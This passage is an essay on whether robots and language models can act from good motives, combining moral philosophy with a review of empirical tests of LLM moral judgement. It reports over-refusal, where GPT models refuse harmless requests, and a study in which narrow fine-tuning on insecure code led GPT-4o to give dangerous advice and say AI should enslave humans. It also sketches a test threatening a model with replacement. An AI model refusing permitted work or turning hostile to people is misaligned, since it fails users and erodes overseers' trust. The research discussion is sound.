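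In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith called it a fetish to care about rightness as such. He started from the fact that when good people change their minds about what is right, their motives usually change too. For example, a voter who decides she ought to support another party will normally want to vote for it. If moral judgements can't motivate by themselves, Smith argued, the new motive must come from a general desire to do whatever is right. But then good people would want justice, or their friends' happiness, only because they are right. Smith thought that good people care about these things directly. A resident might well prefer a nurse who doesn't want her to get hurt over one who only wants to do what duty requires.

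*One Desire Too Many* notes that this complaint is common, but that many philosophers have defended concern for rightness. One defence is that it can take over when affection fails, as when a woman who momentarily feels no sympathy for her husband still spares his feelings. Arpaly replies that neither kind of concern requires feeling anything at the time, since a person can care about morality even while asleep.

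Concern for rightness would also be useful because it would give a robot a reason to look for harms its designers had missed. If they had counted only broken bones as harm, a robot that wanted to do right would have a reason to ask whether other things, such as humiliation, were harms too, while a robot designed only to avoid breaking bones would not.

It is tempting to say that either kind of concern can give an act moral worth. Arpaly argues that this is impossible:

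1. A motive that gives right acts moral worth can't be the motive of a blameworthy act.
2. People who honestly mistake wrong for right sometimes do wrong because they want to do right.
3. So if wanting to do right gives acts moral worth, these people are not to blame.
4. If believing that an act is right excuses someone from blame, believing that an act is wrong deprives her of credit.
5. Huck believes that helping Jim is wrong, so he deserves no credit, although he cares about what in fact matters.

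Arpaly supports the fourth step by comparing moral mistakes with factual ones. Eve isn't to blame if she gives Sasha poison that she honestly thinks is vitamins, and she earns no credit if she gives him vitamins that she thinks are poison. The argument's weak point is its assumption that moral mistakes work the same way. Someone could think an honest moral mistake excuses Eve from blame but still admire Huck for overcoming his.

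The corridor robot doesn't believe that helping is wrong, so the fourth step can't rule out giving it credit. But if credit comes only from wanting to do right, the robot earns none.

### Can a robot want anything?

A robot can have good motives only if it can have motives at all. Arpaly treats concern as a form of desire but doesn't choose a theory of desire, and whether a robot can have desires depends heavily on which theory we use.

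According to one popular theory, a desire is a disposition to act. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker held, roughly, that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On this theory, the corridor robot can want the resident to be safe. The theory can also explain why the robot with the badly placed camera carried on. It falsely believed that a fall was unlikely, or was in a state that works like that belief, but its desire could have been the same as before. On this view, a robot that has learned from rewards wants whatever it is now disposed to bring about, whether or not its trainers intended it.

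However, a disposition to act can seem too little to count as a desire. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear music or the news and sees nothing good about a radio being on. The corridor robot might steady residents in the same way. It can find a route round a chair to reach them, but Quinn's man could do that to reach a radio. If wanting something involves seeing something good in it, the robot's disposition to steady residents doesn't establish that it wants them to be safe.

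In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder argues that desires normally lead to action and pleasure but consist in neither. On his theory, to want something is to treat it as a reward. Representing the thing as having happened helps produce a signal that trains the person's brain to repeat whatever led to it. In humans, the signal involves dopamine. People want the things they treat as rewards, and the theory doesn't imply that they also want the signal.

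A robot could learn in this way. Suppose that it values continuing at 4 and helping at only 2, but sometimes tries helping to see what happens. It helps, recognises that the resident is safe and gives itself a reward of 8. It then moves its value for helping a quarter of the way towards 8:

2 + 0.25 × (8 − 2) = 3.5

A second success raises the value to about 4.6, so the robot now prefers helping. On Schroeder's theory, it could have wanted residents' safety from the start, because it already treated their safety as a reward. It usually drove past them because it hadn't yet learned what to do about it.

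The robot's own recognition that the resident is safe has to contribute to the reward. If a simulator calculates the points from its own records, the trainers are treating her safety as a reward, but it is doubtful that the robot is treating it as one.

| Robot | If desires are dispositions to act | If to desire is to treat as a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed *w*, never learns | Wants the resident to be safe | Wants nothing |
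| Trained on a simulator's points, then learning switched off | Wants whatever it now tries to bring about | Probably wants nothing |
| Rewards itself when it recognises that residents are safe, but has learned only to follow walking frames | Wants to follow walking frames | Wants residents to be safe, but has bad habits |

Schroeder's theory strangely implies that a robot stops wanting anything if its engineers turn off its learning before it starts work. A robot that had wanted residents to be safe would no longer want this, although it would leave its linen to help them exactly as before. The same problem arises for people. Suppose an injury stopped a nurse from learning through reward, but she still went to residents who stumbled and was relieved when they were unhurt. It would be odd to say she no longer wanted them to be safe. This suggests that desires normally cause learning from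 reward but do not consist of it.

Schroeder could reply that the same system in the human brain also drives action and feeling, so an injury to it would affect those too. But engineers can separate learning from action in a robot, and his theory must then leave out everything the robot does.

### Machines that cannot act for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue that there would be an objection to using weapons that choose their own targets even if the weapons made moral decisions as well as humans do, because a machine can't act for the right reasons.

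They consider two accounts of acting for a reason. On the first, the agent needs a suitable belief and desire. On the second, the agent must take some consideration to be a reason, which involves something like believing that it counts in favour of the act. They argue that artificial intelligence has none of these attitudes.

To show why acting for moral reasons matters, Purves and colleagues imagine a racist soldier who obeys all the rules of war but joined a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnic group. They also imagine a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by moral reasons. Many people would object to sending either man into battle, even if he killed only legitimate targets. Purves and colleagues think an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath.

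They allow that other considerations can outweigh the objection, for instance if the machines make far fewer mistakes than people. They also accept the surprising implication that a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians would face an objection that an ordinary landmine doesn't, because only the first chooses whom to kill. One could raise a similar objection to the corridor robot, but not to a handrail, because the robot chooses whom to help. But a resident who is about to fall is better off with the robot, so the objection is very weak in a nursing home.

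Whether machines lack beliefs and desires depends on the theory of desire. If desires are dispositions to act, a machine can have them. If taking something to be a reason means believing that it counts in favour of an act, the corridor robot still doesn't take the resident's danger to be a reason for stopping. But Arpaly's Huck may not believe that Jim's humanity counts in favour of helping him either. Anyone who admires Huck for helping Jim should therefore hesitate to require such a belief of a robot.

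Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, considers the argument unsound. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, grants that the machines don't act for the right reason but points out that real soldiers don't always do so either. He would rather use a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason than soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. He thinks only ideal soldiers would be preferable on motives alone, and even compared with them the weapons might be better because they could save lives.

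The same could be said in favor of a care robot, since a nurse may be rough with a resident he dislikes. But Young's reply works only if machines have no bad motives. If a robot with *w* = 1 has a good motive because it is disposed to protect people, then a robot with *w* = −1 has a bad one because it is disposed to hurt them. So someone who says robots have good motives can't also recommend them for having no bad ones.

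### Following Kant's test without being a moral agent

Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, agrees with the Kantians that AI systems are not moral agents, but thinks they could still follow Kant's principles. She compares them to a child who always tells the truth because her parents insist on it. The child acts in accordance with a moral principle without yet being a full moral agent. Sanwoolu wants us to constrain AI morally in this way without holding it morally accountable.

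Her proposal uses Kant's formula of universal law. A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, such as "I will ignore people in trouble when I am busy". The formula permits people to act only on maxims they could also will everyone to follow. Kant thought nobody could will everyone to ignore people in trouble, because anyone may need help one day.

Critics object that the formula doesn't determine which facts to include in a maxim. Suppose someone has promised to give Toby $5,000. A maxim of keeping promises seems to require her to pay, but not if Toby forced her to make the promise. People use practical judgement to notice that the coercion matters. Sanwoolu argues that transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, have something that serves the same function. They interpret each word in light of the others, so they can distinguish "lies" in "speak no lies"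 from "lies" in "he lies down".

That falls well short of recognising that a forced promise doesn't bind, so Sanwoolu also tried a moral example. In 2024, she asked Google's Gemini about Harry, who baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini rejected the maxim of using such an oven even though it wastes energy. It gave no firm answer on the maxim of using one because he can't afford better, and said he could probably use it this once if he worked towards a more sustainable solution. Sanwoolu took the mention of poverty as a sign that the model could simulate sensitivity to morally relevant facts. She also noted that it reasoned from consequences, such as running out of resources, whereas a Kantian would look for a contradiction in what Harry wills.

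This is one conversation with a model that nobody had trained for the task. It also shows how easily a generously worded maxim can pass. For example, the corridor robot could propose to ignore a stumbling resident just this once while working towards better staffing.

Kant's reason for helping others raises another problem for the robot, which may have no needs that would make a world without help bad for it. It would have to reason about what a *person* could will. Sanwoolu's proposal allows for this, since she suggests training AI systems on the behaviour of people who reason as Kant recommends. The systems would infer these people's aims from their actions and learn to simulate their reasoning.

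Such a robot might behave well, but Sanwoolu doesn't think it would act from duty. She contrasts it with a grocer who has charged fair prices for so long that he no longer thinks about doing so. She still counts his habit as moral because he is capable of moral deliberation, but she wouldn't count the same habit as moral in a robot.

### What the corridor robot would need

| Account | Does the robot satisfy it now? | What it would need |
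|---|---|---|
| Kant: acting from duty | No | The freedom to follow a moral law because it recognises the law as binding |
| Sliwa: wanting to do right and knowing that one does | No | An idea of rightness, a concern for it and knowledge that helping is right |
| Arpaly and Markovits: being moved by what makes the act right | Perhaps | A desire for the resident's safety, and a model of harm that includes more than falls |
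| Purves and colleagues: acting for the right reasons | No, in their view | Beliefs and desires, or the ability to take her danger to be a reason |
| Sanwoolu: following Kantian maxims | No, but it could | A way to form maxims and test them |

Sanwoolu's standard is the easiest for engineers to meet because it doesn't require a motive. Among the accounts that do require one, the view Arpaly and Markovits share is the most favourable to the robot, at least if desires are dispositions to act. On Schroeder's theory, the robot would also have to treat the resident's safety as a reward, which it can't do if *w* is fixed.

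A change that brings the robot closer to satisfying one account can take it further from satisfying another. If engineers replaced *w* with a general aim of doing whatever is right, and the robot learned that helping is right, it might come closer to satisfying Sliwa's account. But Arpaly would no longer have a reason to give it credit, since it would help the resident only because helping was right.

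## What tests of current AI systems show about moral competence

Robots that follow written constitutions leave the decision to a language model, which has no *w* to look up, so developers have to test the model to find out what its answers depend on. Researchers have tested the moral judgement of language models more than that of any other AI system. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) found 69 papers testing it, 2 from 2020 and 34 from 2024.

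The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning even to that of the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026), which May co-wrote in *Nature* with colleagues including some at Google DeepMind, distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. May and his co-authors think people's preference for an AI's reasoning is evidence of performance rather than competence.

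Suppose two models advise the robot to steady the resident, one because she could be hurt and the other because somebody helps in most stories about someone stumbling. They perform equally well until a tester adds that she is lowering herself onto a mat for her exercises, which removes the first model's reason for the advice but not necessarily the second's. Moral competence, in the sense of giving the right advice for the right reasons, is close to what Arpaly requires for moral worth, except that it doesn't require the model to want anything.

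### Telling competence from imitation

Language models are trained on the standard moral dilemmas and much of what people have written about them, so a good answer to the trolley problem may just repeat the training data. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend new cases, designed to detect when a model tailors its answers to what the questioner seems to want. They also recommend repeating each case in different words and formats. In one study they mention, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a brief reply.

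Testing is also difficult because many things can matter morally, and which of them do depends on the situation. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not when it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Testers should therefore vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details of a case and see which changes alter the model's answer. Changing the robot's linen from white to blue should not affect the advice, but adding that the resident has asked the staff never to take her by the arm should change at least the advice about how to help. The look-alike robots required the same method, but it is much easier with a language model because the tester only has to edit a description.

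Customs also differ between cultures, and cleverly designed test cases don't solve that problem. Haas and colleagues suggest that writing tests for particular cultures may take a global effort.

May doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. He also says nobody yet has tests for moral competence, so his doubt is based more on missing evidence than on observed failures.

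### When new labels change the answer

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) tried something like the repetition that Haas and colleagues recommend. They used dilemmas in which a driverless car's brakes have failed and it must kill one group or another. Kazuhiro Takemoto had earlier used such dilemmas to work out which people various models' answers favoured saving.

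When Oh and Demberg repeated his procedure, they found that the cases were unbalanced. Choosing "Case 1" saved the larger group in about three-quarters of the choices between groups of different sizes, and saved the pets in about three-quarters of the choices between pets and people. A model that answered "Case 1" every time would therefore have appeared to favor larger groups over smaller ones and pets over people.

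Researchers balanced the cases and gave them to four models in 16 formats that differed only in details such as labels, order or a punctuation mark. The table shows how often the models' answers differed from those they gave in the original format.

| Model | "Case 1/2" becomes "(A)/(B)" | Labels swapped | Scenarios swapped | Same answer in all 16 formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 65% | 52% | 0% |
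| Mistral 7B | 38% | 10% | 78% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 39% | 43% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 37% | 19% | 12.6% |

Mistral usually chose the same scenario when Oh and Demberg swapped the labels, but not when they swapped the scenarios' positions. They attribute this to a preference for a label, though a preference for whichever scenario came first or last fits the figures better. A robot that chose by position would steady the resident or abandon her depending on the order in which its software listed the options.

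The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer in all 16 formats in one case out of eight, whereas coin tosses would do so in about one case out of 33,000. In cases that differed in only one respect, its answers changed about 16% of the time when the choice was between people and pets, 22% when it was between more lives and fewer, and 70% when it was between men and women. Oh and Demberg treat all of these changes as inconsistency, but someone who thinks that sex makes no difference to whose life to save has no reason to give the same answer twice, and the test offers no way to express that view.

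The models did much better when one option killed people and the other spared them, which shows that they could follow the instructions but had trouble with conflicts between values. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and Oh and Demberg didn't include GPT-4 in this comparison, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. They still give good reason to distrust any moral test that uses only one format.

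### Moral ventriloquism

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looked at the reasons models give. The study tested 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. Someone at Stage 1 might say Heinz shouldn't steal it because he would be punished, while someone at Stage 4 might say he must obey the law. At Stages 5 and 6, people appeal to abstract principles, such as a right to life that outweighs property.

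The researchers posed six dilemmas to each model in three ways: as a plain question, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. They collected three answers from each model to each version, more than 600 in all, and had another language model assign each answer to a stage.

| Stage | Models' answers | Typical for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 4% | about 30% |
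| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Model size made little difference. Even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17. Kasat and colleagues suggest that the models have learned in training to talk like people with mature moral judgement without going through the development that normally leads to it, and they call this "moral ventriloquism".

The high scores alone don't show that. Children reach the later stages through the earlier ones, but a model learns from text that adults wrote, and there is no obvious reason it should start by fearing punishment. Kasat and colleagues also object that the models' average stage hardly varied between dilemmas, from 5.28 for one about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. They argue that a system that gives the same output for different problems isn't reasoning about them. But only the stage was the same,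 and a moral philosopher would probably also appeal to principles in all six cases while saying something different about each.

The most interesting finding is that some models gave Stage 5 or 6 justifications for actions that fitted Stage 3 or 4. This gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the "thinking" version of Qwen3-235B, two models trained specially for reasoning. Across all the models, though, justifications and actions mostly went together.

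However, Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not actions. Heinz could steal the drug or leave it for reasons at any stage, so it is unclear what makes an action a Stage 3 action. It would be stronger evidence of inconsistency if a model argued that Heinz should steal the drug and then chose to leave it. Kasat and colleagues propose a similar test, using pairs of dilemmas in which the grandest-sounding answer conflicts with the correct one.

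Kasat and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Developers reward models for the kind of language that Kohlberg put at the top of his scale, so high scores may reflect only that overlap. The models that scored the answers had similar training, and no people checked the scores. The researchers also accept that answers alone can't prove what is going on inside a model.

### Noticing what matters

Most tests present the model with a moral issue that researchers have already identified. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, all but one required a verdict, and 33 also required a justification. Twenty-three tested whether the model could identify which facts were morally important, and three tested whether it could recognize that it needed more information. By their count, only one paper gave the model a raw stream of information and left it to find the moral issue.

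The robot in the corridor gets only raw sensor data. Its camera shows a floor, a trolley, some visitors and a woman whose left foot is at an odd angle, and the robot has to notice for itself that she is stumbling. If someone instead types "a resident is stumbling", that person has already done most of the noticing.

*Beyond Verdicts* surveys other people's tests, but the same group had also run its own in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025). MINT Lab's unsigned summary, *Language Model Moral Competence*, describes two experiments. One experiment used cases from published collections, and GPT-4o scored significantly higher than non-expert people on four of five measures. For the other, the researchers wrote new cases that hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Several models did significantly worse than people on these cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet became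 much worse at identifying the relevant facts.

Newer models may have overcome this. Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, concedes that the earlier work used only twelve cases and describes a larger test with 1,000. His team asked models for the morally relevant facts in each case, then asked again after adding distractions such as irrelevant detail or a surrounding chat. The models picked out much the same facts both times, though the distractions completely disrupted a very small model's answers. Lazar thinks models have more or less mastered this skill for written cases, but acknowledges that the test may be too easy. The test also compares each model's answers with its own earlier ones, so a model that missed the same fact both times would appear consistent.

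He is more cautious about how well models pick out the morally relevant facts in what they are shown, which is the skill a care robot would need most. His lab has labelled those facts in 190 first-person video clips, but it has no human scores for comparison and draws no firm conclusion about how well models do.

### The case that models reason better than their scores

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that a prominent test underrates language models. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) describes this test as a way to tell coherent moral reasoning from "surface-level compliance". Philosophers wrote a marking scheme for each of 1,000 dilemmas, listing the points a good analysis should cover. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered only about 70% of the weighted points.

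Zhu and Lazar object that the philosophers had to list every relevant point, while the models had to write an essay, and a good essay leaves things out. When they asked the same three models to write marking schemes, the schemes included 84% to 89% of the points the philosophers had listed. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' schemes broke the test's rule that criteria should be general, and that rewriting those schemes raised the models' essay scores by about 18 points on average.

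The comparison is fairer, but it may be too generous to the models. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, captured 81% of the philosophers' points in its marking schemes, but its essays scored only 54%. If such a weak model can come within a few points of Gemini 2.5 Pro on marking schemes, listing considerations can't take much moral skill. Zhu and Lazar say that writing a marking scheme shows what a model knows, while writing an essay shows whether it can organise that knowledge into a sound answer. A robot also has to act on its answer before a falling resident reaches the floor.

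Like models, people are inconsistent in their moral judgements. MINT Lab describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and human participants reported which abstract values they endorsed and judged how wrong particular acts were. The models' abstract values explained between 1% and 10% of the variation in their judgements of particular acts. For people, the figure was between 17% and 38%, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained. So if inconsistency alone disqualifies a model, it also disqualifies most people. Lazar still thinks developers should demand more of models, because people have institutions and neighbours to restrain them when their judgement wavers.

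### Moral concepts inside a model

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for moral concepts inside 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Finding them would be some evidence that the models are doing more than ventriloquism. A model turns whatever it reads into long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded the activations for short scenarios about care, averaged them, and subtracted the average for other scenarios. This gave a direction in the model's internal space that stands for care. They did the same for fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

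They then checked these directions against Reddit posts that people had already labelled by moral theme, and found that the models separated the themes much as people do. Finally, they intervened while a model was working:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

Changing α shifted the model's moral answers in predictable ways, so the directions influence what the model writes and are not just a by-product of processing its input. Models trained only to predict text already had this structure, and later training changed parts of it.

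This is good evidence that the models have more than a stock of moral phrases, but having a concept of care doesn't mean that they care. A torturer needs a concept of pain, and the aggressive robot in the shell game used the same information about the woman's goals as the ethical one. The strength α is also similar to *w*, since an engineer can raise it, lower it or make it negative from outside.

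### How deep trained benevolence goes

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed that training that never mentions morality can worsen a model's conduct. They gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. When they then asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes gave dangerous advice or wrote that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

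In a control experiment, the users said they wanted insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same, but this training hardly affected the model's other answers. The damage seems to have depended on what the original examples implied about the assistant, namely that it deceives people who trust it. Researchers at OpenAI later reported, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), that a few hundred harmless examples could undo the damage.

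Vanderelst and Winfield made their robot hostile by changing the line of code that governed how it treated the other player. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write shoddy software, and this also changed how it treated people in general. If the model had merely memorised a separate polite answer for each topic, it should have kept most of them. Its good conduct on different topics therefore seems to have a common source, as one would expect of something like a character. But a nurse who took a second job writing shoddy software would be unlikely to start giving her friends dangerous advice, whereas a small amount of training can replace the model's character.

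Lazar has a hypothesis about why. He pictures a model that has only learned to predict text as a mixture of countless possible characters, from which later training brings out one. That character may not extend far beyond the situations in the training. His team tested how coherent models' preferences were by writing "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a better outcome than the last, and having models choose between each rung and unrelated statements. If a model's preferences are coherent, higher rungs should win more often. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a model without the later training. They were less coherent on subjects further from that training.

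Lazar hasn't yet tested the hypothesis itself. If it is right, a model that is reliably considerate in conversation might be much less considerate when in charge of a linen trolley, because that task is very different from most of its training.

This doesn't show that the model lacked a good motive before the extra training, just as resetting *w* wouldn't show that the corridor robot had lacked one. But a nursing home would be unwise to rely on a motive that a software update could accidentally reverse.

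### What such tests could show about motive

A model can recognise what is right without doing it. Lazar distinguishes the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them, and says his lab has mostly tested the ability. If a desire is a disposition to act, a model's essay on why one should help the resident is only indirect evidence that the model wants her to be safe.

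Lazar's team tested one kind of conduct, refusal, by asking models to help people get around rules, some of them reasonable and others unjust or absurd. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition. xAI's Grok made as little distinction but tended to help, even with obviously harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished better between the cases. The GPT models refused harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so harm can't have been what decided whether they refused, though someone who saw only the harmful cases might think the models scrupulous.

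A model's statements about its own feelings are even weaker evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind humanlike language, as people see faces in clouds. A model can write "I'm worried she'll fall" because people write such things about someone who is stumbling. The sentence would be better evidence if the robot slowed down whenever its model wrote it, and only then.

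Students in Batson's experiment had to take electric shocks if they wanted to help Elaine. Tests of language models rarely involve a comparable sacrifice. Of the 69 papers in *Beyond Verdicts*, 66 used fixed sets of cases and only 2 let the model act in a changing situation. In one of the two, by Hendrycks and colleagues (2021), agents played text adventure games. MINT Lab reports that using a model's moral knowledge to influence the agents' choices reduced immoral behaviour by 39% without making them worse at the games. This result is useful to engineers, but it doesn't show what the agents would have done if behaving morally had lowered their scores.

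A tester could put a language model in charge of the corridor robot, tell the model that the home will replace it if the linen is late again, and then have a resident stumble. If the model stopped, and kept stopping when the tester reworded the threat and reordered the options, its choice would depend more on the danger to her than on the threat. But to call this a sacrifice, the tester would have to show that being replaced is a loss for the model.

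## Whether morality requires consciousness and feeling

A nurse who misses a concert to stay with a frightened resident gives up something she would have enjoyed. If the nursing home replaces the corridor robot's model because stopping for residents made the linen late, that may not be a loss for anyone. Many people would say that nothing can be a loss for the model unless it has phenomenal consciousness, meaning that it has experiences and there is something it is like to be it. Some philosophers think the robot would also need experiences to be moral, however often it stopped for residents.

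### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that matches a human being molecule for molecule but experiences nothing. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends just as people do, but it would feel no empathy and no guilt. She thinks it couldn't be a moral agent, and that algorithms can't be either, since they also feel nothing and copy much less of what people do. Her argument is roughly this:

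1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, so it must understand and care about what it does to others.
2. Nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without knowing what pain feels like, and nothing can care without feeling.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. So algorithms can't act for moral reasons and aren't moral agents.

Véliz imagines a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them. In her view, the person's aching arms don't give the robot a reason to help, and it is only following an instruction. It doesn't know what aching arms feel like and has no desire to relieve them. Véliz doesn't require people to have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. But they must have felt some pleasure and pain to be able to imagine what they are about to do to someone and flinch.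 She therefore concludes that any explicit ethical agent, in Moor's sense, would also have to be a full one.

Véliz argues that an algorithm without feeling can only follow substitutes for moral reasons. A programmer might give it a rule against making people cry, but that rule would stop it from vaccinating children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but a case that nobody had listed would eventually arise.

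The zombie is a problem for this last point because, by definition, it does whatever its human double would do. If the double would vaccinate the child, so would the zombie, so it doesn't lack skill at finding the right act. If it still isn't a moral agent, feeling must matter to morality in some way that doesn't show up in conduct. Today's algorithms may lack both the feeling and the skill, so it is easy to blame a missing feeling for a mistake that better engineering could correct.

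Kenneth Einar Himma made a similar case in 2009. Semler (2025) reports in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that Himma held that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. If moral agents must be capable of both, they must be conscious.

Torrance, in *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?*, describes a stricter view without endorsing it. His "moral producers" and "moral consumers" are roughly moral agents and moral patients, and on the strict view a robot can be neither, for these reasons:

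1. Moral status of either kind requires genuine mental capacities, such as intelligence and autonomy.
2. Genuine mental capacities require a mind that has experiences and some emotional response.
3. An electronic robot has no such mind and only simulates these capacities.

Torrance also mentions a more lenient view, that a robot soldier without feelings could still be a producer because it makes life-and-death decisions for itself. Whichever view is right, he thinks people will need a "paraethics", a set of quasi-moral expectations about how robots should behave.

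Both Himma's argument and the strict view depend on what counts as understanding or intelligence. If "genuine" understanding means conscious understanding, their conclusion follows easily, but anyone who thinks a robot could understand without consciousness will reject that premise.

### A life behind the judgement

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, begins with Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who left no instructions. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If treatment continues, Zack will probably live another ten years, with a reduced quality of life. Adam consults a phone app that accurately predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise, does what it suggests and sleeps soundly.

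Sparrow thinks most people will find this a caricature of moral thought, though they would see nothing wrong with using an app to work out mortgage payments. Anyone competent could do the mortgage calculation for Adam. But if he later comes to think that he was wrong about his father, the remorse will be his and not the app's. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow argues as follows:

1. A moral decision belongs to the particular person who makes it, and that person must be capable of remorse.
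2. Only a being with a life of its own, and with a face and body that can express what it feels, can intelligibly be said to feel remorse.
3. Machines have no such lives, faces or bodies.
4. So machines can't make moral decisions.

He makes a parallel argument about advice. People listen to someone who has faced a similar choice because her life gives weight to what she says. A sentence that is profound coming from her can be banal when printed on a tea towel. A machine has no life that could give its words this weight, so he thinks its advice can help at most in the way a book can, by suggesting ways to frame the problem.

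Suppose two care-home residents fall at the same time, and a robot working in the corridor can reach only one of them. The other breaks her hip. A nurse in that position might think about it for years, even if nobody blamed her, whereas the robot would log the incident and resume its work with the linen.

Sparrow's claim differs from Véliz's because it concerns what other people could make sense of, and a creature could feel pain without having an expressive face. He argues that nothing a machine displayed could remove the doubt about whether it felt anything, and that talk of remorse is empty where nobody can tell real remorse from fake. However, a completely paralysed woman can't show remorse either, and nobody concludes that she can't feel it. Sparrow could reply that she has lived among people who came to know her. He allows that a machine might meet his condition if it shared our lives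 and could express itself much as we do, though he struggles to imagine one and doubts that it would still be a machine.

His argument is also more convincing about difficult judgements than about simple help, such as catching a falling resident, which doesn't require moral authority. In Rowlands's account, a moral subject can have moral motives without being responsible for what it does, so a robot incapable of remorse might still be a moral subject.

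### Three capacities that may not need consciousness

Semler replies to such arguments by imagining engineers who can give a robot any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. The robot would still have what philosophers call access consciousness, meaning that information is available throughout its system for use in memory and reasoning. Semler thinks moral agency requires access consciousness. She argues that such a robot could have four capacities that moral agents need: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding.

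On the standard theory, an action is intentional if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler points out that people often have these states without feeling anything. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and takes her passport to Zurich, but having that belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling any longing. A sceptic could object that Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious, so their examples don't show that something with no experiences could believe or want anything. Semler answers that the main theories define belief by what it represents, the behaviour it explains or its connections with other states, without referring to experience. Theories of desire don't refer to experience either, except those that tie desire to pleasure.

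In her sense, having a concept means being able to use it accurately and flexibly. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Having moral concepts also involves distinguishing moral rules from conventions. The corridor robot fails on both counts. It can represent a resident's fall but can't combine "fall" with anything outside its model. If its designers gave it a penalty for entering the staff kitchen, it would treat entering the kitchen as the same kind of thing as letting someone fall, only less serious. But neither failure seems to come from a lack of conscious experience.

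Pain is a harder case because it is difficult to separate from how it feels. Semler replies that people also have a third-person concept of pain, which they use when someone else is hurt. A robot could know what causes pain, how it changes people's behaviour and that they want it to stop. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno compares someone who has never felt moral emotions to a blind person with a device that detects colours. The blind person can name the colour of everything she touches, but can't grasp why one colour seems calming and another doesn't. Semler thinks she still has the concept of red, and could learn which colours calm people and why.

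Responding to moral reasons means noticing what matters morally, treating it as counting for or against an act, and being able to change one's decision accordingly. In Semler's example, Aleks can get home sooner by a route on which he would injure a bystander. He might notice that she would be hurt but not treat this as a reason to go the other way. Conversely, someone who has trouble reading faces may fail to notice that a person is in pain, but treat the pain as a strong reason once he learns of it.

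The corridor robot can notice that someone has stumbled and change what it does. It also counts the person's likely fall as a reason not to continue, though only as a number. Véliz would object that the robot can't feel moved by that reason. Semler replies that people sometimes act on a conclusion without feeling moved by it, and that feelings can also mislead them, as a nurse's fondness for one resident may.

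### Understanding harm without having felt any

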